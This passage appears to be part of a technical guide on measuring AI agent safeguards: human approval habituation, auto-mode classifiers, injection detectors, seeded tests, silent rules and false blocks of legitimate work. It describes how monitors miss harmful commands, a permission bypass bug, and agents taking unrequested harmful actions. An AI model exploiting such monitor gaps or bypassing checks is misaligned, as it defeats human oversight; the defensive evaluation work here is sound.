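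The classifier also has to judge a command without seeing its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same command and a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks had a harmful outcome and 3.9% of the harmless twins were blocked. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with a check that first runs the command in a sandbox and reports what changed, harmful outcomes fell to 6.9% and blocked twins to 2.0%. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier in both arrangements, so these are not error rates for Anthropic's deployed product. But any model that sees only the command would struggle to tell the twins apart.

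### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant a harmful request, called a seeded request, among ordinary ones. Anthropic paid for such an experiment through a research vendor. The 1,053 testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

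The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that testers had approved, but allowed 6 that testers stopped. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern fits habituation, a weakening response to something after repeated exposure. But the post does not say whether the vendor assigned the timing at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster from the start.

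The environment may have made people less careful than they would be at work, since they had no code of their own to lose and presumably wanted to finish a paid session. The post doesn't list the commands, so a reader can't check whether they resemble the mistakes agents make or happen to be easy for the classifier to catch. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests either side refused in the same sessions, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test.

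Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The same post promotes longer autonomous runs and reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

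A system may score well on a test even if its safeguard contributes little. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off and no additional safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The models resisted almost all of the attacks without auto mode, so it could have lowered the success rate on this test by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

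Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode rate will be lower even if auto mode is no safer.

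### Decision time, effort and refusals by type

Hossain and colleagues ran a seeded test in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half on harmful requests and half on harmless ones. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the harmful ones, taking a median of 16.3 seconds. Another group also saw the exact action, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 87.5% of the harmless requests and 32.5% of the harmful ones, taking a median of 38.6 seconds.

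Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the share Anthropic's testers stopped. They knew their task was to judge requests, half of the requests were harmful, and twelve decisions leave little time to form a habit. A seeded test in a live deployment therefore needs to keep the planted requests rare and spread them through the working day, so that the people being measured don't expect a test.

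Short decision times are the most informative. A reviewer who approves a long command in one second can't have read it carefully, but one who takes an hour may have been away for most of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests on GitHub. The median time between a pull request's creation and its review rose from 3.9 hours in each reviewer's early period to 13.5 hours in the late one, but most of that time could be waiting. To measure reading time, a log needs to record both when the reviewer opened the request and when they responded.

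The same reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests early on and 36.8% later. They left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust does. But they did not measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would find fewer faults, so they would approve more of it and leave fewer comments.

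Refusal rates for different types of request can also suggest whether people review them carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People also reject plans because they would prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they overlook dangerous commands. Comparing refusal rates within one type of request would be more informative. If approvers refuse 3% of commands that list files and 3% of commands that delete them, they are probably not telling the two apart.

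In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as consent to future actions, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

A fall in approvals can also mean that people are supervising in another way. Learn Anthropic's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of research by Anthropic, reports that full automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions and step in more often while the agent works, but a log of approvals alone would not record those interruptions.

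### Comparing rates before and after a safeguard

An operator with one deployment often can't run a controlled experiment and has to compare the periods before and after a safeguard was added. Gutierrez Public Lab (2026), one practitioner's self-published project, did this with 771 sessions (sometimes called "session-days" in the write-up) of a coding agent over 100 days. The practitioner listed 150 ways the agent could fail, dated 123 protective measures from file histories, and reconstructed 131 incidents from logs and notes. For 140 of the 150 failure modes, there was not enough data to judge whether any measure worked.

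The main positive result concerns a guard on a Gmail tool. The failure it targets happened five times in the 690 sessions before the guard was added and never in the 81 sessions after. The audit counts this as a 100% reduction, but at the old rate, 81 sessions would produce 0.6 failures on average, and none about 56% of the time.

The guard also blocked four attempts, which is better evidence that it had an effect. But four attempts in 81 sessions is nearly seven times the earlier failure rate. Earlier failures may have gone unrecorded, one task may have produced several retries, or the guard may also have blocked harmless calls.

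Gutierrez Public Lab's *Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* describes the method as an interrupted time series, borrowed from epidemiology. In its full form, this method measures an outcome at regular intervals, estimates the trend before a change, and compares what happened next with a continuation of that trend. A common version fits this equation:

y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t) + error

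Here y(t) is the number of failures in week t, and T is the week the safeguard starts. D(t) is 0 before week T and 1 from then on. The term b is the existing trend, c is the sudden change when the safeguard starts, and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

Suppose the retailer records 20, 18, 16 and 14 wrong changes to customer records in four successive weeks, adds a check, and then records 12, 10, 8 and 6. The average falls by almost half, from 17 to 9, but failures were already falling by two a week and kept falling at the same pace. The equation therefore gives zero for both c and d, so these data show no effect of the check. The audit compared average rates without modelling a trend, so it could not have detected this problem.

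Even with the full method, an evaluator can mistake the effect of another event for the safeguard's. A new model released in the same week would produce the same jump. People also tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad run, which is often followed by a more ordinary one anyway. Gutierrez Public Lab admits to choosing guards based on whatever had gone wrong most recently. A similar deployment without the safeguard can serve as a comparison, because a general improvement would appear in both.

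A new detector can also make recorded failures rise. In the audit, recorded attempts to destroy a database went from zero to 0.0523 per session after the practitioner installed a guard against them. Nothing had recorded such attempts before. If an agent had always destroyed two databases a month and the guard then blocked both attempts, the log would show an increase from zero to two even though the agent no longer destroyed any databases.

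The practitioner takes the higher count as proof that the guard works, but false alarms would also raise the count, so someone has to label each block as correct or a false alarm. Running the detector in shadow mode first makes the comparison fairer, because the same detector then measures the periods before and after blocking begins. Counting attempts and completed harm separately also helps, because a safeguard that blocks actions should reduce completed harm even if attempts stay the same.

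### Triage for a noisy safeguard

Unlabelled firings can be too numerous for anyone to read. Techzine reports that a monitoring product from Codenotary covers more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, or some 210,000. At 30 seconds each, reading a day's flags would take about 220 people working eight hours. Techzine does not give the share of flags that were real problems.

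A modest count can also mislead. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll-software company, include a denial by the auto mode classifier, and offers this as evidence of "real work". If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and judged 26 calls in a typical session, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if the agent never proposed anything dangerous.

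Triage starts with grouping the firings by cause. An analyst can sort them by rule, tool, software version and input hash, and count the tasks involved as well as the firings. The retailer's injection classifier fired 500 times, and 40 of those firings were real injections. Suppose that of the 500, 200 come from one newsletter with identical text, 180 come from customer emails that quote the shop's own returns instructions, and 120 have no common cause.

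The analyst then labels a sample from each group. One label covers all 200 copies of the newsletter. For the emails that quote the returns instructions, the analyst might read 30 and find them all harmless, but the other 150 could still plausibly contain about 15 injections. That is too many to risk here, so the analyst reads all 180. If all of them are harmless, the 40 injections are all among the remaining 120 emails. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then zero in two of the groups and 33% in the third, compared with 8% overall.

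People's responses can provide labels with less work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's automated code reviewer were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025), authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Neither figure measures precision exactly, since an author may make a pointless change to end a discussion or ignore a correct warning. But if nobody acts on a rule's warnings, those warnings are good ones to read first. For approvals in Codex, Trębacz and colleagues track user overrides, added delay and the commands that the reviewer flags most often.

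The labels help the operator choose between four remedies.

**Retuning** changes a safeguard's threshold or instructions. It works best when false alarms score lower than true ones. The operator has to measure misses again afterwards, because a setting that raises fewer alarms usually catches less. Claude Code's second stage reduced false alarms but also missed more.

**Narrowing** excludes a harmless group from what the safeguard checks. The retailer could exempt the newsletter by a hash of its exact text, so that later issues are still checked, and remove its own returns instructions from emails before the classifier reads them. Firings would fall from 500 to 120, and the classifier would catch the same 40 injections and miss the same 10.

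**Merging alerts** suits safeguards that fire on the same events. If a malformed refund triggers both the schema check and an error from the payment system, the analyst needs one alert with both reasons. Both checks can stay in place in case one fails.

**Removal** makes sense when nearly all of a safeguard's firings are false alarms and another safeguard also catches the few real cases. Before removing it, the operator can move it to shadow mode and keep planting harmful cases to see whether anything gets through that it would have stopped.

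The retailer may be able to narrow its approval prompt. Suppose its 8,000 requests were 5,000 address corrections, of which approvers refused 10; 2,000 added notes, of which they refused 5; and 1,000 changes to bank details, of which they refused 225. Asking only about bank details would cut the prompts by 87.5% and keep 94% of the refusals. But if the approvers had stopped reading the routine requests, they could have approved harmful ones without this showing in the refusal counts. Before dropping those prompts, the retailer should plant some harmful address corrections and notes, and have someone who is not under time pressure re-examine a sample of the approved ones.

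## Safeguards that never fire

The hypothetical retailer's refund-limit rule, which should block any refund of $1,000 or more, evaluated 10,000 refunds and blocked none. This could have any of six causes, and different evidence points to each.

### Six causes of silence

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The hazard did not occur | The payment system has no record of a refund of $1,000 or more, and no other safeguard blocked one |
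| Nothing reached the rule | The payment system recorded more refunds than the rule evaluated |
| An earlier safeguard took its cases | The log shows another safeguard blocking refunds of $1,000 or more |
| The rule is broken | A record shows an amount of $1,000 or more, or no amount at all, with the verdict "pass" |
| The harness ignores the verdict | A record shows the verdict "block", but the payment went through |
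| The rule's presence deters the agent | The agent proposes large refunds once its instructions no longer mention the limit |

If the harness ignores a safeguard's verdict, a dashboard that counts blocked actions shows zero even though the safeguard fired. Forcing the rule to return "block" for every refund on a test account would expose the fault, because the refunds would still go through.

For the refund rule, the most useful log field is the score, the refund's amount. If the largest of the 10,000 amounts is $640, the rule had nothing to block. If every amount is blank, the rule is reading a field that the payment tool does not supply.

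Mundane problems can keep a safeguard from checking the traffic it should. Redpanda gives customers a checklist of possible causes when a guardrail doesn't fire. The guardrail or one of its policies may be switched off, the model provider's settings may not refer to it, it may check only replies when the problem is in requests, or the request may have gone straight to the provider. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a formally verified runtime check, whose decisions provably match the formal meaning of its policy. Even so, the proof protects a deployment only if the check receives accurate data and every consequential tool call passes through it.

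Rules can also be broken from the start. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into rules for tool calls. Some of the rules read an argument that the tool did not accept, or depended on a tool that did not exist. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer, and repaired or rejected those rules. Without the checks, most of the rules put into service would have been inoperable. With a stronger model, 6 of 91 candidate rules still read a missing argument.

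The effect of such a defect depends on how the harness treats missing data. If missing data counts as a pass, the rule fails open and never fires. LeanGuard fails closed, so it refuses an action if any relevant part of the policy can't be evaluated. The same defect would therefore block every call, and someone would soon notice. Jarmak's hook failed open, so when a program was missing, it stopped enforcing its rule without any warning.

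An operator can check whether a hazard occurs at all by running the agent without the safeguard in a test environment and applying the rule to the recordings afterwards. Sankar and colleagues did this with five language models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They found at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 episodes, that had changed the state of the system. If such a search finds nothing, the reason may be that the test tasks lack the situations that lead to the hazard.

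Deterrence is harder to identify. An agent whose instructions mention a refund limit may never propose a refund above it, whether or not any code enforces the limit. Yu, Kim and Choi had to rule out a similar explanation when they tested their rules on a banking benchmark with planted injections. No attack succeeded in 288 pairings of a task with an attack, but the agent might never have tried to carry any out. They found that the rules had blocked 37 calls towards the attacker's account in four of the tasks alone.

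Comparing attempts with and without a safeguard takes many runs. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once per condition. The agent and the simulated customer both behaved with some randomness, so two runs of a task could diverge before the safeguard had denied anything. A difference between them would therefore not be evidence that the safeguard deterred the agent.

### The rule of three

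Zero firings do limit how often the rule is likely to fire on similar traffic. If each refund has the same independent probability p of triggering it, the probability of no firings in n refunds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 10,000 refunds, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. Doctors use the same shortcut for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

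The bound is weaker if the refunds are not independent. If one customer's repeated requests produced 2,000 of the 10,000, the retailer has seen less variety than it would have in 10,000 independent refunds. The bound also stops applying if the traffic changes, for instance when the retailer starts selling furniture.

Even a sound bound says nothing about whether the rule can catch a violation. Leaving aside false alarms, the fire rate is the product of two quantities:

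fire rate = v × r

Here v is the share of refunds that break the limit and r is the rule's recall, the share of those violations it catches. The data show only that their product is probably below 0.0003. If v is zero, r could be anything from 0 to 1. If the payment system's records show that 200 of the 10,000 refunds were over the limit, v is 0.02 and r is probably below 1.5%, so the rule barely works. Measuring recall requires violations, and if the traffic contains none, the retailer has to supply them.

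A rule that works may be worth keeping even if it rarely fires. Suppose the agent proposes an over-limit refund once in 100,000 refunds, and each would cost the retailer $50,000. A rule that catches them all saves an average of $5,000 per 10,000 refunds, yet it has a 90% chance of not firing in any given 10,000. If the rule costs $200 per 10,000 refunds to run and maintain, removing it because it never fires would be a mistake.

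The upper bound is a poor estimate to use in this calculation. Using 3 in 10,000 as the violation rate would put the expected saving at $150,000, thirty times the figure above, and would justify almost any safeguard. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk, which for the retailer might include past refund errors by human staff.

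*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that comparing upper bounds can mislead too. If another of the retailer's rules had never fired in 100 evaluations, its bound would be 3 in 100. That is a hundred times the refund rule's bound, but only because this rule was evaluated fewer times.

### Shadowed rules and vacuous passes

Network administrators met the problem of silent rules long before AI agents existed. A firewall compares each packet of network traffic with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, classify the ways in which such rules can interfere with each other. Three of them can leave a rule with no effect:

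- **Shadowing:** an earlier rule matches every packet that a later rule would match, but takes a different action, so the later rule never applies.
- **Redundancy:** another rule takes the same action on the same packets, so removing the redundant rule changes nothing.
- **Irrelevance:** none of the traffic that passes through the firewall could match the rule.

Their software finds these faults by comparing the rules field by field, without waiting for traffic. It also compares firewalls placed one after another, because an upstream firewall can block traffic that a downstream one permits, even if each firewall's own rules have no faults.

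Agent permissions can have the same fault. In the Claude Code 2.1.74 release notes, Anthropic reports fixing a bug that let users' "allow" rules bypass "ask" rules set by their organisation. If an organisation required a prompt before a certain command, a user's rule allowing that command could have kept the prompt from ever appearing.

The retailer's schema check could similarly keep cases from reaching the refund rule. Suppose the check runs first and rejects any amount with more than three digits as malformed. Comparing the two definitions is enough to show that no refund of $1,000 or more can then reach the refund rule. The schema check still blocks these refunds, but only by accident. If someone later widens the field to handle prices in yen, the retailer will depend on the refund rule, which has never blocked anything.

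Al-Shaer and colleagues treat redundancy as an error because extra rules slow the firewall down. That objection is weaker for agents, because a simple rule takes microseconds while a language model takes seconds. A second safeguard is also useful if the first one fails. Their method works only for rules that check exact fields, such as a tool's name or an amount. An operator can't read an injection classifier's definition and tell which texts it will flag, so they have to run two classifiers on the same inputs to find where they overlap.

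A similar problem occurs in formal verification, where a program called a model checker tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a modelled system. The property might be "whenever the agent proposes a refund of $1,000 or more, a person approves it before payment". If the model allows refunds only up to $999, the property passes because its condition never arises. Engineers call this a vacuous pass and look for it by checking whether any run can meet the condition.

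Vacuous passes are not always faults. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers dismiss some of the vacuous passes their tools find, and that certain definitions of vacuity are slow to check. They say that one type, temporal antecedent failure, always indicates a problem. It occurs when a property's condition is a sequence of events that can never be completed. The retailer, for example, could have a rule requiring approval for any refund that follows a disputed charge. If the harness logs disputes under a different name from the one the rule uses, the sequence never completes and the rule never fires. Counting how often each part of a condition is met, as well as how often the rule runs, would reveal the mismatch.

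### Seeded tests

A seeded test sends a safeguard an input that must trigger it. For the refund rule, the test could run as follows:

1. **Choose a harmless violation.** The script requests a $1,000 refund on a test account that the retailer owns, so a failed test moves no customer's money. Jarmak warns that a test whose failure can change production data turns into an incident.
2. **Send it through the live path.** The request enters the harness where the model's tool calls enter it, under the current configuration. Calling the rule's code directly would miss a disconnected rule.
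3. **Check the verdict.** The refund rule itself has to return "block". If the schema check rejects the request first, the refund rule remains untested.
4. **Check the enforcement.** The payment system should have no record of the refund.
5. **Check the log.** It should contain one record with the right rule, version and verdict, and a label that keeps the test out of the fire rate.
6. **Send a permitted request.** A $999 refund on the same account should go through, because a rule that blocks everything would pass the first five steps.
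7. **Repeat the test.** The script runs every day, and again after any change to the model, the harness or the rule.

A test that fails at one of these steps also helps locate the fault. If the refund goes through and the rule has no record of it, the request probably never reached the rule. If the record shows a pass, the rule is broken, and if it shows a block, the harness did not enforce it. The readiness test in guardscope similarly requires both a refusal and a log entry before measurement begins.

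Repeating one test many times mainly shows that the path stays intact. If 300 daily tests pass without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of days with a fault near 1%. Those tests do not show that the rule would block a refund in another currency, or a large refund split into several small ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls against explicit rules, recommends three other kinds of test. Rule-coverage tests check that every rule fires at least once. Mutation tests alter a rule, for instance by raising the limit to $10,000, to check whether the existing tests then fail. The third kind uses scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, since someone who forgot about currencies when writing a rule will probably forget them in the tests too.

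Some faults appear only when another component fails. Jarmak recommends testing a gate in a contained environment by removing each of its dependencies in turn and by trying rejections, timeouts, expired approvals and alternative routes to the same action. A rejected action should fail whichever route the agent tries.

### When better models make harness parts unnecessary

Some parts of a harness stop firing, or stop helping, because the model no longer needs them. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described removing several such parts from a harness that builds whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*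 describes them as "dead weight" on the newer model.

With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed a scheme that split the work into short sprints. An earlier attempt to cut many parts at once had failed to match the original harness's performance and left it unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one at a time. The engineer kept the planning agent because the applications had fewer features without it, and moved a separate evaluator agent, which had tested each sprint, to the end of the run. The evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that the model already did well, but in a music application it still found that the record button captured no sound. These conclusions rest on one engineer's judgement of a few long builds.

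The context resets and sprints were capability aids that compensated for something the model did badly, and their value shows up in the quality of the finished work. Protections against harm limit the damage from mistakes, attackers and misuse, and they can become more necessary as the model becomes more capable. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier Anthropic design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as access credentials. Narrowing the credentials' permissions would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with them. Anthropic expected that assumption to weaken as the model improved, so it moved the credentials out of the code's reach instead.

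Tests by Sankar and colleagues show why ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks need separate treatment. In customer-service tasks without a safeguard, a model acting as judge flagged policy violations in about 15% of episodes for the two smallest models and 5% to 8% for the three larger ones. The judge was the largest of the five, so it also graded itself. On a different benchmark, of deliberate attacks, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 46.7% for the smallest model to 74.4% for one about eleven times its size, then fell to 40.3% for the largest, which came from a later release. An operator who removed a safeguard because ordinary mistakes had become rare could be doing so just as attacks became more effective.

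One component can do both jobs. The retailer's schema check helps a weak model correct its malformed calls, which a better model would seldom make, but it also keeps malformed data out of the payment system.

### Retiring a silent safeguard

Before removing a silent safeguard, an operator can work through five steps:

1. **State the hazard.** Write down what the safeguard should prevent, how much harm it would do, and whether the agent's tools still make it possible.
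2. **Test the safeguard.** If it fails a seeded test, repair it and start counting again, because its past silence is no evidence that the hazard is rare.
3. **Run it in shadow mode.** Remove any mention of it from the agent's instructions, so that deterrence can't explain continued silence. If the hazard is severe, keep another protection in force meanwhile.
4. **Remove it.** Take out one safeguard at a time and keep its configuration, so that it can be restored quickly.
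5. **Watch for the hazard.** Use a record that does not depend on the safeguard, such as the payment system's list of refunds, and decide in advance what would bring the safeguard back. Repeat the assessment when the model or its tools change, including a switch to a smaller, cheaper model.

By the rule of three, the minimum length of step 3 is 3 divided by the highest rate the operator can tolerate. A short extension adds little evidence. Gutierrez Public Lab planned to remove a guard that had not fired in over 470 sessions after 90 more sessions without an incident. Those 90 sessions would lower the upper bound only from about 0.64% of sessions to 0.54%.

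If the retailer can tolerate one over-limit refund in 100,000, it needs to see 300,000 refunds without the rule firing before removing the rule, thirty times as many refunds as in its table. The rule costs almost nothing to run, so waiting that long to remove it makes little sense. The retailer could keep the rule and test it every morning, or have its payment provider refuse refunds of $1,000 or more, which would enforce the limit even if a request bypassed the harness.

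## Measuring the legitimate work that safeguards obstruct

The invented retailer's approvers refused 240 of the 8,000 write calls the agent proposed. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, but the retailer can't count them from its log, because a refused call never runs and nobody sees whether it would have done harm. If an approved call sends a parcel to the wrong address, however, the customer will complain. Over time the retailer collects plenty of evidence about harmful calls its approvers allowed, but very little about harmless calls they refused.

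Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants' outcomes don't reliably show what the detained ones would have done, because the judge may have separated the two groups using factors that aren't recorded in any database, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Similarly, the retailer's 7,760 approved calls are a poor guide to the 240 refused ones.

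Their remedy relied on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, the lenient judges release some people whom the strict judges would have detained, and those people's outcomes supply some of the missing data. The retailer could assign write calls to its approvers at random and follow up the calls that only the lenient approvers tend to allow.

### Estimating the false-block rate

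A more direct method is to have an expert label a random sample of the blocked actions. Suppose the expert reviews 100 of the 240 refusals and judges 70 of them authorised and harmless. The estimate is then 168 false blocks, with a 95% interval from about 145 to 187 (60% to 78% of the refusals). The false-block rate is the number of false blocks divided by the number of harmless calls. The retailer doesn't know the number of harmless calls exactly, but this hardly matters when harm is rare. Whether 80 or 300 of the 8,000 calls were harmful, 168 false blocks are about 2% of the harmless ones.

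An expert can label authorisation more reliably than harm. The record usually shows whether the customer asked for the change, but the expert has to guess what the change would have led to. Experts who know that every call was refused may also lean towards agreeing with the refusals, so the retailer should mix in some approved calls and hide the original decisions.

In shadow mode, a safeguard records its verdict but lets the action run, so the operator can see what the action did instead of guessing, at least for the first verdict in each task. Any harm the action causes is real, so shadow mode suits cases where the possible harm is small or easy to undo.

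Appeals are easy to collect, but they give only a minimum count of mistaken refusals. If customers appeal 50 of the 240 refusals and win 45 times, the approvers made at least 45 mistakes. The 90% success rate does not apply to the other 190 refusals, because people appeal when they have a good case, and many never find out that a safeguard caused the problem.

The operator can also write tasks it knows to be harmless and count how often the safeguard obstructs them. Most of the research below uses this method because the tasks are known in advance to be legitimate. The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Hardly any safeguard will block a question about opening hours. A refund to a gift card already on the customer's account is a better test because it closely resembles a refund to an unapproved card.

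### Calls flagged, tasks interrupted and tasks lost

Published figures on false alarms use different units. An evaluator can count:

- the share of harmless calls that a safeguard flags
- the share of harmless tasks that it interrupts at least once
- the share of harmless tasks that fail as a result.

Customers care most about failed tasks, which are the hardest to measure. An agent fails some tasks even without safeguards, so the evaluator needs a run without them for comparison. An agent can also find another way to finish a task after a safeguard interrupts it.

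In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure false alarms and completion separately. They attach six guardrails in turn to the same agent and give it 300 safe and 300 unsafe household tasks in a 3D simulator. They report the share of safe tasks that each guardrail wrongly intercepts and the share that the agent completes. They find a trade-off between protection, usability and speed, and no guardrail is best on all three. Even 300 safe tasks leave some uncertainty. A guardrail that wrongly intercepted 15 of them would have a false-positive rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

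A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one call can be serious for a long task. If a safeguard wrongly flags each harmless call with independent probability f, the share of n-call tasks that it interrupts is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False flags per harmless call | 20-call tasks interrupted | 100-call tasks interrupted | 500-call tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 33% | 87% |
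| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

The middle row uses the false-positive rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier. A safeguard would have to falsely flag no more than about one call in 2,000 (0.05%) to interrupt at most 5% of 100-call tasks.

Readers of the table may overestimate how many tasks fail, because agents can recover from some false flags. If the agent recovers from each false flag with probability q, the share of tasks lost is 1 − (1 − f(1 − q))ⁿ, where f is the false-flag rate per call and n is the number of calls in the task. With a false-flag rate of 0.4% and a recovery probability of 65%, a safeguard interrupts 33% of 100-call tasks and causes 13% to fail.

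In practice, false flags also tend to cluster, because one mistake about a task will lead a safeguard to flag several of its steps. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), the safeguard allows an agent only the tools listed in a plan, and the plans left out the tools needed for 8.5% of the calls in harmless runs. With independent errors and four calls per run, about 30% of runs would have needed a missing tool, but the actual figure was 15%. Extrapolating from a per-call rate can therefore overstate the number of tasks affected, so an evaluator should count interrupted tasks directly.

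### Exempting lookups and adding a second reviewer

Shavit's safeguard follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools. It then writes a plan that names the tools the task needs, any argument values the request determines, and any steps that must happen in a certain order. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the plan. It blocks calls that are outside the plan or out of order, and usually gives a milder flag to calls with unexpected arguments.

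The tests used recordings of an older model, GPT-4o, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel tasks. Shavit set aside 21 of its 97 tasks for development and tested on the other 76. The plan check interrupted many harmless tasks, and two changes reduced the damage:

| Design | Harmless calls flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check alone | 26.5% | 31 of 76 (40.8%) | 25 of 76 (32.9%) |
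| Lookups exempt | 14.9% | 25 of 76 (32.9%) | 19 of 76 (25.0%) |
| Lookups exempt, plus a second reviewer | 10.9% | 21 of 76 (27.6%) | 15 of 76 (19.7%) |

The exemption covers tools that only read the user's own data, such as a calendar search. The second reviewer is a reasoning model that re-examines each flagged call and can release it. It sees the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the text that tools returned, which might contain injected instructions. Together the changes cut the share of blocked tasks by 13.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 22.4.

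Neither change raised the estimated attack success rate in these recordings. Measured at the step that would do the damage, it was 3.0% in all three designs, with an interval from 0.6% to 6.4%. The reviewer released 9 of the 41 harmless calls that were still flagged after the exemption and none of the 242 harmful ones. The choice of exempt tools matters, though, because a tool that seems only to look things up, such as one that fetches web pages, can also send data out in its requests. When Shavit exempted that tool too, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8% in a comparison that averaged three sets of plans.

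Because the study used recordings, it can't show how many of the 25 blocked tasks would have failed in a live run, where the agent might have found another route. Its estimate of usefulness counts every blocked task as a failure, which lowers completion from 67.1% without a safeguard to 49.1% with the plan check alone. In AgentDojo's own live runs, a similar safeguard that restricted the agent to a preselected set of tools left completion at 69.7%, no lower than without it.

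### Correct blocks in harmless tasks

A safeguard can be right to block an action in a harmless task, because an agent can go about a legitimate request in a forbidden way. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. It simulates customer service at a retailer, and it pairs each task in which a customer wants something that policy forbids with at least one harmless task of the same kind.

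The experiment covered two runtime checks. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to a call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results, but has no access to the conversation. Policy-Guard uses a language model to compare the call with the written policy, a checklist and the whole conversation. When either check blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can then try again. Six models each attempted 207 harmless tasks, giving 1,242 episodes (single runs of a task) per check.

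| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless episodes with at least one block | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
| Harmless episodes where an authorised call never got through | 0 | 101 (8.1%) |
| Average completion of harmless tasks (92.7% with no check) | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Blocked episodes that still ended correctly, including attacks | 100 of 109 (91.7%) | 331 of 512 (64.6%) |

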